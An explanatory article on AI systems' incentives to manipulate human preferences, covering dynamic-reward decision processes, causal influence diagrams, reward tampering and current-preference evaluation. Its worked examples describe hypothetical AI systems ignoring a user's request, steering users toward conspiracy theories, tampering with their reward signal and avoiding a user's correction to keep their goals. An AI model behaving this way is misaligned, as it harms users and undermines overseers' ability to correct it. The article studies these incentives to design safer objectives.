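# Removing AI Systems' Incentives to Manipulate Human Preferences

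## How an AI can gain by changing what people want

Preference manipulation is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people want. Developers usually train a system to do well on some measure of human satisfaction, such as clicks, ratings or approval. The system can raise that measure by serving a person better, but also by changing the person so that they like what it already offers or judge it less strictly. The score alone does not show which of these happened. Researchers have therefore proposed training objectives under which the system gains nothing by changing the person.

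*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. The assistant therefore meets its objective best by ignoring her request and supporting her eating fast food. Alice ends up sincerely satisfied, but when she made the request she would have been horrified by this outcome.

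Most alignment methods treat what a person wants as fixed, so they cannot detect a problem when an AI changes it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) finds this assumption both when developers adopt one set of values as a permanent target and when they personalise an assistant to the preferences it currently infers for its user. It cites Kanwal and Tran, who argued in 2026 that alignment should instead be the problem of "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences".

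### Rewards, policies and decision processes

In reinforcement learning, a system takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores what happens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

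A policy is the rule by which the system picks its actions. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward,

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1,

where s stands for the state, a for the action, and H for the optimisation horizon, the number of steps that count.

The model assumes, among other things, that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and that a designer can write down rewards so that maximising them amounts to doing the intended task. Everitt and colleagues question the second assumption, because a capable agent may interfere with the process that computes its reward. Carroll and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if that process were secure, because a person's reward function changes over time and the AI can influence how it changes.

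Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, meaning anything in the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ). The transition rule now takes the state of the world, the cognitive state and the AI's action, and gives the joint probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state. An action can therefore change Alice's reward function, much as an action in the grid can move a rock.

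Each reward function R(s, a, s′; θ) is what the best available technique for learning rewards would return if someone applied it to the person in state θ. It therefore reflects passing moods and biases, not just the person's deepest values. For example, the technique might infer from someone's clicks that they "prefer" clickbait. The paper expresses doubt that anyone will gain access to a person's one true reward function, if there is such a thing.

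Once several reward functions are in play, "total reward" has no definite meaning until somebody decides which θ scores which step. Real-time reward is the objective that scores each step by the θ the person has at that step:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), again from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

This is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or post) also optimise something close to this when they learn by reinforcement, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

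Carroll and colleagues found that treating θ as one more feature of the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, does not avoid the choice. The rewritten model either uses real-time reward again, adopted without argument, or leaves open which version of the person should score each step.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a person named Bob can be in a natural or an influenced state. At each step, the AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which puts him in the natural state. In the natural state, Bob gives 10 points to each step in which the AI does nothing and −100 to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. In the influenced state, he gives 100 points to each step in which it shows him conspiracy theories and −100 to each step in which it does nothing.

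Suppose Bob starts out natural and the AI maximises real-time reward. The first exposure earns −100, because natural Bob scores it. Each later exposure earns 100, because influenced Bob scores it. Over H steps, the AI collects −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2). If it leaves Bob alone, it collects 10H. With two steps, influencing Bob earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. So with three or more steps, the best policy is to influence Bob immediately and keep him influenced.

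Each version of Bob can also score a whole course of action, including the steps where he would be in the other state. Natural Bob wants no conspiracy theories even if he later comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants them even if he later stops believing.

| What the AI does for H steps | Total by natural Bob's scores | Total by influenced Bob's scores | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
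| Never influences | 10H | −100H | 10H |
| Always influences | −100H | 100H | 100(H − 2) |

By natural Bob's preferences, the AI's best policy is never to influence him, while by influenced Bob's it is always to do so. Real-time reward uses natural Bob's scores for the first step and influenced Bob's for every later one, so natural Bob's objection counts for less the longer the process runs.

A defender of real-time reward could accept the arithmetic and conclude that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That conclusion assumes that welfare adds up over time and that 100 points from one version of Bob equal 100 points from the other. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. The defender might also say that natural Bob's score of −100 is not negative enough, and that if he minds so much, it should grow more negative with the number of steps at stake. Carroll and colleagues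 reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to reverse the result, natural Bob could adjust his again, and the scores would never settle.

They call this kind of disagreement normative ambiguity. A dynamic-reward process is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, so it cannot be ambiguous in this way. Bob's case could be unambiguous too if he still preferred to be left alone after being influenced.

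Most people will side with natural Bob. The paper then gives a second example, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired Diana to work out, which energises her. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Energised Diana scores it at 100 and wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The states, transitions and scores match Bob's exactly, yet here it is tempting to side with the Diana produced by the AI's influence, though nudging her against her present wishes may be paternalistic. A rule that looks only at the mathematics cannot side with both natural Bob and energised Diana. A designer must either judge which influence is legitimate or find an objective that doesn't need that judgement and accept its drawbacks.

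### Influence, incentives and manipulation

To say that an AI influenced Bob, one needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the AI always does nothing, and look at how the person's cognitive state would develop under it. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of that development:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy optimal under it influences the person in this sense. Real-time reward therefore creates an incentive to influence Bob when H is 3, but not when H is 2, because the best policy then leaves him alone. The definition covers influence as a side effect as well as influence as a means to reward, so it is broader than the causal tests in some other work.

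Neither word implies that anything bad has happened. A tutor or a therapy chatbot that left its users' cognitive states untouched would be useless.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe it along four dimensions: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They count behaviour as intentional if it can be understood as part of a planning process towards some objective, and make no claim about whether the system has a mind. Manipulation may not require harm. Changing the default on an organ-donor form can raise registrations by relying on people's inertia, and some would call that beneficial manipulation.

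Covertness has the most support, because it separates manipulation from persuasion, where people generally know that someone is trying to change their mind. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that covertness is only a good proxy for manipulation, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when it is done openly.

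A system with an incentive to manipulate people may never exploit it, either because it had too little data or training or because its training settled on another strategy that was good enough. A language model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating human text, with no reward for influencing anyone. The 2023 paper nevertheless predicts that training incentives will account for a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. The case for changing objectives relies on this claim, which is a forecast rather than a measurement. There is better evidence that systems with such incentives can affect people. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably shifted users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice.

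### Preferences, beliefs and feedback

Alice's assistant could raise its satisfaction score in several ways without improving her diet. It could change her preferences by getting her to stop caring about healthy food. It could tell her that the burger is healthy, so that she still wants healthy food but wrongly believes she is getting it. Or it could leave her preferences and beliefs unchanged and alter her rating before the training system receives it, so that the recorded score no longer reflects what she wants or believes.

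The variable θ does not separate preferences from beliefs, because the techniques for learning rewards from people do not separate them either. Bob is a borderline case, since a conspiracy theory is mainly a set of beliefs. Carroll and colleagues agree in the dynamic-reward paper that it seems strange to say someone's reward function has changed when only their beliefs about the world have. They suggest that a designer who could model beliefs separately might score each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The assistant would then gain nothing by lying to Alice about the burger, though it might still gain by talking her out of her concern for her health.

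Everitt and colleagues study reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with its feedback channel. They distinguish the intended reward, which tracks the task, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, and ask when an agent can gain by making the two differ. The agent might tamper with the reward function itself. In one of their hypothetical cases, an agent that gets wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update to install a reward function stuck at the maximum. An agent might also interfere with the human feedback that trains the reward function, or with the information about the world that the reward function takes in. When a person does the scoring, deceiving that person is close to tampering with that information.

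The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms alter users' emotions to get more "likes", and they count this as tampering with the reward process, though it could also be described as changing the users' cognitive state. The distinctions still matter when choosing a remedy. If a designer fixes Alice's original preferences as the standard, the assistant gains nothing by making her like fast food. But Carroll and colleagues show that an assistant with this kind of objective may still gain by influencing what she wants in other ways, such as keeping her keen on healthy food when she would otherwise have changed her mind. If its score depends on her own report of how things went, it can also gain by misinforming her. Making the record of Bob's clicks tamper-proof would still let a system gain by making him enthusiastic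 about conspiracy theories, because the record would accurately include the resulting clicks.

### Where a designer can intervene

The decision process offers several places to take the gain away:

- Which preferences do the scoring. In place of the θ of the moment, the objective can use the preferences Bob has at the start, or those he would have had without the AI.
- Which causal effects count. A designer can optimise the system against a model of the world in which its outputs have no effect on the person's preferences, so that converting Bob brings no calculated benefit. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues classes this as hiding an incentive, since the model is deliberately inaccurate and the real effect is still there.
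- What the objective penalises or forbids. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes one cap on how far a system may shift a person's preferences in a single step and another on the total shift, both relative to a baseline policy.
- How far ahead reward reaches. With a horizon of two steps, converting Bob does not pay. Clickbait can pay within a single step, however.
- Who gives feedback, and when. Evaluators can judge hypothetical actions instead of the ones the system took, or wait until they have seen the consequences, and the evaluator need not be the person whom the system was in a position to influence.

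## Testing an objective for incentives to influence people

Before training a system, a designer can check whether its objective would let it gain by changing a person's preferences. One check is to draw the decision as a graph and look for a path from the system's choice, through the person's preferences, to the reward. Another is to work out the best policies and see whether they all leave the person with different preferences than inaction would. An objective can pass either check and fail the other.

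### Drawing a recommender's decision

A causal influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Decision nodes are the system's choices, utility nodes are the rewards it maximises, and chance nodes are the other variables, such as a user's tastes. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Arrows into a decision node, called information links, show what the system can observe when it chooses. The arrows cannot form a loop, so a variable that changes over time needs a separate node for each time step.

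Suppose a recommender chooses what kind of posts to show Bob for a month, and its reward is the number of times he clicks. The decision node is the posts and the utility node is the clicks. The chance nodes are Bob's original tastes, the system's profile of him, and the tastes he has once the posts have had their effect. The arrows are:

- original tastes → profile, because the system builds the profile from Bob's past behaviour;
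- profile → posts, which is an information link;
- original tastes → new tastes, because people mostly go on liking what they liked before;
- posts → new tastes, because what Bob sees can change what he likes;
- posts → clicks and new tastes → clicks, because a click depends on both the post and the person.

Each arrow is a claim about what would happen if someone changed a variable, and records of past behaviour are often not enough to test such a claim. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a farmer who wants to relate the time of year, rain, a lawn sprinkler and how slippery the pavement is. A graph in which slippery pavement causes rain can fit the farmer's data as well as the correct graph does. It fails only when used to predict the effect of an intervention, because it wrongly implies that drying the pavement would stop the rain.

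The recommender raises the same difficulty. If people who like conspiracy theories see a lot of them, the system may be following people's tastes or shaping them. Only in the second case could it gain by changing what people like. The blog post *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes a related result, that an analyst can infer some incentives only from a causal model.

### The path test

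Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive by means of a hypothetical swap. Take an optimal policy and change one variable, X, to the value it would have had under a different decision. Let the actual decision keep all its other effects. If the expected reward changes, the decision's effect on X matters to the reward. In symbols, the system has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d such that

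E[U(X_d) | o, π*] ≠ E[U | o, π*].

Here U is the total reward, o is what the system observes before choosing, X_d is the value X would take under decision d, and U(X_d) is the reward with X set to that value.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this works for Bob. Gardening posts don't change his tastes, but a month of conspiracy theories makes him want more of them.

| Posts shown for the month | Clicks with original tastes | Clicks with changed tastes |
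|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 10 | 2 |
| Conspiracy theories | 4 | 30 |

Showing Bob gardening posts earns 10 clicks and showing him conspiracy theories earns 30, so the best policy is to show conspiracy theories. But the same conspiracy posts would earn only 4 clicks if Bob had the tastes that a month of gardening posts would have given him. The system therefore has an instrumental control incentive over Bob's tastes, and 26 of the 30 clicks its best policy earns come from changing them.

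Designers often lack such numbers, but they can still use a test that needs only the graph. *Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. A directed path is a route that follows every arrow forwards. The recommender's diagram contains the directed path posts → new tastes → clicks.

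One half of the proof shows that a missing path rules the incentive out, whatever numerical values the graph is given. If no directed path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the system decides, so the swap changes nothing. If no directed path leads from X to the reward, the swap can change X but not the reward.

Finding a path shows only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would create the incentive. The actual numbers may not. If Bob's changed tastes produced the same clicks as his original ones on both kinds of post, the system would gain nothing by changing them, even though the path would still be in the diagram. A path also doesn't show how large an incentive is, or whether it is an incentive to change Bob's tastes or to keep them as they are.

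*Agent Incentives* also considers a redesigned recommender. The designer learns a model of Bob's original tastes, freezes it, and rewards the system for the clicks that the model predicts. Only the middle column of the table now counts, so gardening earns 10, conspiracy theories earn 4, and the best policy is to show gardening. The posts can still change Bob's tastes, but no arrow leads from his new tastes to the reward, so the control incentive is gone. Whether a designer should want to serve a person's old tastes is a separate question.

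This proof depends on the diagram being accurate. Suppose an engineer later updates the "frozen" model with Bob's recent clicks. His new tastes then affect the model, which affects the reward, so the path exists again. Leaving out an arrow is a strong claim that one variable has no direct effect on another.

An earlier version of the test included incentives that a system might have no way to act on. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted an incentive wherever a system could score higher if it were free to set a variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that, by this standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause that. Requiring the path to start at the system's decision excludes such cases.

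This test also agrees with one account of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines what it means for a system to cause an outcome intentionally, and shows that this definition has the same graphical criteria as the control incentive. Under this definition, an optimal recommender with the frozen model may change Bob's tastes but cannot do so intentionally.

The analysis above applies to an objective and a causal graph, and a trained system may not behave as the best policy would. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it identifies the incentives in a given causal graph. The paper instead specifies a mechanism for adding incentives to a running agent and measures whether the agent's behaviour changes.

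### Information and repeated decisions

The recommender with the frozen model can still get more reward by learning about Bob. *Agent Incentives* includes a test for the value of information, which a variable has if the system could get more reward by observing it before choosing. The frozen model fixes the reward for each post, so a system that cannot read the model can get more reward by learning what Bob originally liked. If it can read the model, learning his original tastes doesn't help further, because they affect the reward only through the model. Much of this incentive is welcome, because a recommender needs to learn about its users to serve them well.

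Over several decisions, however, the search for information can itself become a reason to influence someone. Suppose the system chooses posts for two months, cannot read the frozen model, and uses Bob's clicks in the first month to guess what the model contains. Those clicks come from his tastes at the time. The diagram then has a longer path:

first month's posts → Bob's tastes → observed clicks → second month's posts → predicted clicks.

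The system could gain by keeping Bob's tastes easy to read, or close to what they were, even though his new tastes never enter the reward directly. The 2019 paper draws a similar distinction between incentives for direct control and incentives for information. In its fitness-tracker example, the incentive to influence a person's physical activity is for direct control, while the incentives to influence the step count and the tracker's firmware are for information.

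Strictly, the path test in *Agent Incentives* doesn't cover this two-month case, because it applies only to diagrams with a single decision. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) avoids this restriction by examining one action at a time and assuming that later actions follow the policy the system expects to use. Those later actions then behave like chance nodes, which leaves only one decision.

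The result can depend on the policy assumed for the system's other decisions. Making Bob keen on conspiracy theories this month is worth little if the system will never show him any afterwards. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes this dependence using a notion from Koller and Milch, in which one decision relies on another if changing the rule for the second can make a previously optimal rule for the first suboptimal. A graphical test can show that two decisions are independent in this sense, so an analyst can settle one without first settling the other.

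*MONA* (2025) applies the path test to each action under a training method of the same name, which rewards an action for its immediate result and for an overseer's approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates control incentives over every state and reward that follows an action, while MONA limits them to the state the action directly produces and the two rewards attached to that state. An incentive to influence people can still remain within that limit. If a single post can change Bob's tastes at once, those tastes are part of the next state, and a path to the reward may still run through them.

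The diagrams so far also treat Bob as a mechanism that reacts to posts. But some users act strategically, for example by not clicking on a video because they don't want to see more like it. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes multi-agent influence diagrams, which can represent another party's choices as decisions instead of chance events. Such a diagram could give Bob his own decision and utility nodes. The designer would then need to know what Bob is trying to achieve, as well as how he tends to react.

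### Influence without a path

Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive as present exactly when every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would under inaction. Their definition does not use paths.

Suppose the recommender with the frozen model shows Bob only gardening posts for a month, which turns his mild interest into an obsession that he would not have developed if left alone. The frozen model still predicts 10 clicks for gardening and 4 for conspiracy theories, so showing gardening posts is still the only optimal policy. Bob's obsession does not affect the reward, so no path to the reward runs through it, and the objective passes the path test. But every optimal policy gives Bob tastes that he would not have had under inaction, so under the definition of Carroll and colleagues, the objective creates an incentive to influence him.

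Their own, more extreme example is an objective that rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. The reward doesn't depend on the person, so there is no control incentive. But if random actions happen to shift the person's preferences, successfully optimising the objective will reliably shift them.

Carroll and colleagues use "incentive" to include side effects that the system gains nothing from, though they acknowledge that earlier work would call these accidents of optimisation. They include them because a person's preferences change either way, and because they doubt that side effects are always mild enough to ignore. A designer who relies on the path test alone has to assume that they are mild enough, an assumption that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

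A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows that the assumption can fail. Their simulated users become more interested in whatever topics a recommender shows them. Removing the recommender's incentive to control users' preferences slowed the drift but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

Carroll and colleagues' definition does not catch everything that the path test catches, though they call it broader. In their earlier example, a system that maximises real-time reward over two steps does best by leaving Bob alone, for a total of 20, so it has no influence incentive. But it does have an instrumental control incentive. If the first step stays as it is, with a reward of 10, but Bob's preferences are replaced with those he would have had after seeing conspiracy theories, the best policy for the second step is to show him more of them. That gives a reward of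 100, for a total of 110. The replacement leaves out the −100 reward from first showing him conspiracy theories, and only that penalty makes influencing Bob worse than leaving him alone over two steps.

The path test can therefore warn a designer early about influence that does not yet help the system meet its objective. It also needs less information than the inaction test, because a graph is enough. The inaction test requires knowing the best policies, predicting how preferences would develop under each of them, and defining "doing nothing" in a meaningful way, which is hard for a recommender that has to show something.

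Both definitions refer to every optimal policy. If two policies tie for the highest reward and only one of them changes Bob's tastes, the objective therefore creates no influence incentive, but training could still produce the policy that changes them.

Neither definition separates good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues add a rough way to describe the direction of influence. They say an objective creates an incentive towards a particular state of mind if that state is the most likely one at the end under any optimal policy, but not under inaction. Later work on causal influence diagrams also covers side effects by defining an impact incentive as a system's tendency to influence something, whether that influence helps it earn reward or is only a by-product.

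## Judging future outcomes by present preferences

The recommender with the frozen model gains nothing by changing what Bob likes, because its reward depends only on his original tastes. Current-preference evaluation applies the same idea to systems that act over many steps. The system scores every future outcome by the preferences people have now, even if those preferences will have changed by the time the outcome occurs. If Bob dislikes conspiracy theories today, the system gives a low score to a future in which he enjoys them.

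Let k be the present step and m the last one. A standard reinforcement learner maximises real-time reward, which can be shortened here to

Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ), summed from t = k + 1 to t = m.

Current-preference evaluation changes one subscript:

Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ), over the same steps.

A system can raise the first sum by bringing about a θ that gives high scores to whatever happens. This does not work for the second sum, because θₖ is already fixed when the system chooses its action at step k.

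### Machines that can rewrite their own goals

The method comes from work on programs that edit their own code. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that an immediate rewrite gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The program evaluates both options with its existing utility function, so it can switch to an easier goal only if switching scores higher under the old goal, which it usually will not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of an agent tampering with its own reward function. They call his solution current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

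In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) compared four kinds of agent that can modify their own code: agents that maximise reward, pursue a goal, make predictions or seek knowledge. They used a test called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether such agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Daniel Dewey's argument, also from 2011, that agents with human-designed utility functions will alter their environments to score well without doing what the designers intended.

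As a remedy, Dewey proposed an agent that learns its utility function. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that this agent holds a probability distribution over possible utility functions and updates it from experience by fixed rules. The agent scores each possible future by the distribution it would hold if that future came about. Its conclusions can change even though its learning rules don't, and an agent of this general kind may gain by steering what it learns. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out when some value-learning agents have this problem and gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

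### Planning with or without the change

The new formula defines how a system scores a future, but not how it predicts one. At step k the system maximises reward according to θₖ, and at the next step it will use θₖ₊₁, which may be different. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after someone corrects its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call such behaviour time-inconsistent and distinguish two ways an agent can plan when its reward function may change.

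A TI-considering agent (TI for time-inconsistency) takes changes to its own objective into account when it predicts the future. It plans backwards from the last decision, working out what it would do under each reward function it might have by then. For the decision before that, it takes those later choices as given and finds the action with the best results under the reward function it would have at that step, and so on back to the present. If its reward function is going to change, the agent predicts that its later actions will score badly under its present one. It can therefore gain by keeping its reward function as it is. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would preserve their goals for this reason.

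A TI-ignoring agent ignores the change when it plans. It finds the best plan according to θₖ, assuming it will carry out the whole plan under θₖ, and takes the first action. At the next step it makes a new plan using its reward function at that time. A change of reward function has no consequences in its calculations, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing one. Everitt and colleagues adapted this approach from work by Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt.

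Both agents maximise the same sum, but they put different states into it. The TI-considering agent uses the states it expects to occur when later reward functions determine later actions. The TI-ignoring agent uses the states that would occur if θₖ determined every action, even when it won't.

### The three agents in the grid

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid where an agent can alter its own reward function. The reward at each step is

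θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each θ is either +1 or −1. Each number has its own tile on the floor, and stepping on the tile flips the number's sign. A user stands on another tile. When the agent steps there, the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1, which is the intended task. The agent starts with these values the wrong way round, so it begins with a reward for gathering rocks.

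A standard agent sets both numbers to +1 by visiting one of the two tiles once, then gathers both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives 2 points per step, although the intended reward is 0.

The TI-considering agent doesn't do this. It gains nothing by making diamonds valuable later, because it scores outcomes by its present reward function, which penalises diamonds. It also predicts that visiting the user would turn it into a diamond gatherer, which that function scores badly, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

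The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting cell, and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the short route to the rocks passes over the user. As the agent passes, the user corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds from then on.

| Agent | Tiles that flip its rewards | User's correction | What it gathers |
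|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Uses them to make both rewards positive | Avoids it or undoes part of it | Rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Leaves them alone | Avoids it | Rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Leaves them alone | Accepts it | Diamonds |

The last result depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on gathering rocks. Methods that treat the user's input as evidence about the intended task give an agent a reason to visit the user.

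Everitt and colleagues do not recommend one variant for every purpose. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents as well as from the user, so the choice depends on whether protecting the reward function matters more than letting the user change it. A TI-ignoring agent is simpler to program because it does not need to predict future reward functions, but it optimises for a hypothetical future, which may restrict how developers can train it.

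### What the reward function must not do

The comparison relies on three assumptions about the reward function, each of which can fail:

- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may gain by changing it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it gives no clues about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent may gain by modifying its reward function to see how the user reacts, since the reaction could reveal something useful. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will never see its later reward functions, so it does not need this assumption.
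- It is state-based, meaning that the score for a step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function is then in force. Suppose instead that a reward function added a point for every step on which it was still installed. Even a TI-ignoring agent would then gain by protecting it.

Under all three assumptions, a TI-considering agent can gain from influencing its reward function only by preserving it. A TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by influencing its reward function if the function is private and state-based.

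Neither result stops an agent from feeding its reward function false information. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent can add fake diamonds to its observations. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view would reward the fakes, even if the designer had made the function impossible to change. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of its environment instead of from its observations. This safeguard is separate from current-preference evaluation, but a designer can combine the two.

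### From code to people

Carroll and colleagues examine the same idea for a person whose preferences can change. Their initial-reward objective scores every step by the person's cognitive state at the start, θ₀:

Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

Developers come close to the initial-reward objective when they learn a reward model from a person once and then train a system to maximise it over long interactions. This objective keeps the person's old preferences throughout, whereas the TI-ignoring method switches to their new preferences at each step.

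Using a person's preferences in place of a program's reward function undermines the privacy assumption. A reward function in code influences only the agent's behavior, but Bob's preferences also influence what he reads, buys and tells his friends, all of which can change the outcomes that the AI's objective scores. An AI that ignores future changes to its objective (a TI-ignoring AI) can still affect these outcomes by changing Bob's preferences. It plans as if it controlled all its own later actions, but it still has to predict Bob's actions, which depend on what he wants.

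One of Carroll and colleagues' examples, which they admit is implausible, shows how an AI could exploit this. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. By Charlie's initial preferences, the outcome improves from −1 to 0. By his new preferences, it scores −5, because he misses his new target and worries about it. The AI has changed Charlie's preferences in order to satisfy his old ones. In a causal influence diagram, the path runs from the AI's action through Charlie's target and his drinking to the reward, even though the reward is calculated using only his initial preferences.

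The other two assumptions are doubtful for people as well. If Alice suddenly stops liking a restaurant, she may have learned something about its kitchen, so her new preference can be evidence about the world. People also have preferences about their own preferences. Natural Bob might hope never to become someone who enjoys conspiracy theories. If so, his present reward function is not purely state-based. Carroll and colleagues' model can express such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest extending it so that a reward function can score changes from one reward function to another.

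### Preference lock-in

An AI that serves old preferences can also get in the way of new ones. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical variant of *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game in which a human and a robot put onions into pots and deliver the finished soups on plates. Each soup takes three onions and is worth 25 points. The human also enjoys some jobs more than others, and gets θ extra points for each onion and 1 − θ for each plate. Doing a job makes the human like it more, so delivering an onion moves θ halfway towards 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway towards 0.

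Suppose the human starts at θ = 0 and so cares only about plates and the score. While exploring the kitchen, the human notices that they could drop an onion into a pot on the way back with almost no effort, which would help the score. But this would move θ to ½, making the human want a larger share of the onion work. The robot scores everything by θ = 0, which gives an extra point for a plate and nothing extra for an onion. It can therefore gain by blocking the human from the onion, even where delivering it would have increased the reward. This would prevent a preference change that the human would have reached through their own choices.

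An AI can lock in preferences even when it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose that Bob is already in the influenced state when the AI learns his preferences. The best policy by influenced Bob's scores is always to show him conspiracy theories. If Bob returns to his natural state by chance and no longer wants them, the AI shows them anyway, which puts him back in the influenced state. Putting him back adds nothing to the score, because the objective gives 100 points for showing him conspiracy theories in either state. The AI therefore has no control incentive over his preferences under the path test from *Agent Incentives*. It does have an influence incentive under the comparison with inaction, because Bob would have become natural again if the AI had left him alone.

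This case is troubling because Bob's starting preferences were the product of influence. Current-preference evaluation protects whatever preferences it starts from, regardless of where they came from. Carroll and colleagues describe a more ordinary risk with a therapy chatbot. Its developers first learn a user's preferences, then train the chatbot on simulated conversations to satisfy them. If the user begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage those patterns, even though the user would have come to question them later.

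### The reluctant poet

A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though poetry wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

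Judged by Derek's initial preferences, the assistant's best policy is to urge him into poetry and keep him there. His preferences then move away from the initial ones, which the assistant still serves. The assistant gains nothing from this change, which results from living the life that ranks highest by his initial preferences.

Once Derek is an unhappy poet, he scores each further step at −10. The initial-reward objective doesn't include that score, so the assistant's best policy would be the same if the score were −10,000. Carroll and colleagues therefore say that the objective can do arbitrarily badly when measured by real-time reward.

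One can defend the assistant because Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and nobody manipulated him into wanting it. Many people accept years of discomfort for an ambition and would be grateful for encouragement. But this justifies the first push better than the ones that follow. Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable to keep someone constantly unhappy only to satisfy a goal he no longer holds, and an assistant optimising the initial-reward objective will do this for as long as it runs.

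### Measuring preferences again

An obvious reply is that an AI that checked Derek's preferences from time to time would find out that he was miserable and stop. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for an AI that replans at every step using the person's current preferences. They describe this as essentially the TI-ignoring method. The table compares it with the initial-reward objective. Diana is the tired woman whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, and the clickbait user enjoys clickbait at first but becomes disillusioned after seeing it.

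| Person | AI keeps the initial preferences | AI updates them at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, natural at the start | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Bob, influenced at the start | Always shows conspiracy theories | Shows them for as long as he is influenced |
| Derek | Always urges him to write | Urges him until he is unhappy, then stops |
| Clickbait user | Always shows clickbait | Shows clickbait until the user is disillusioned, then news |
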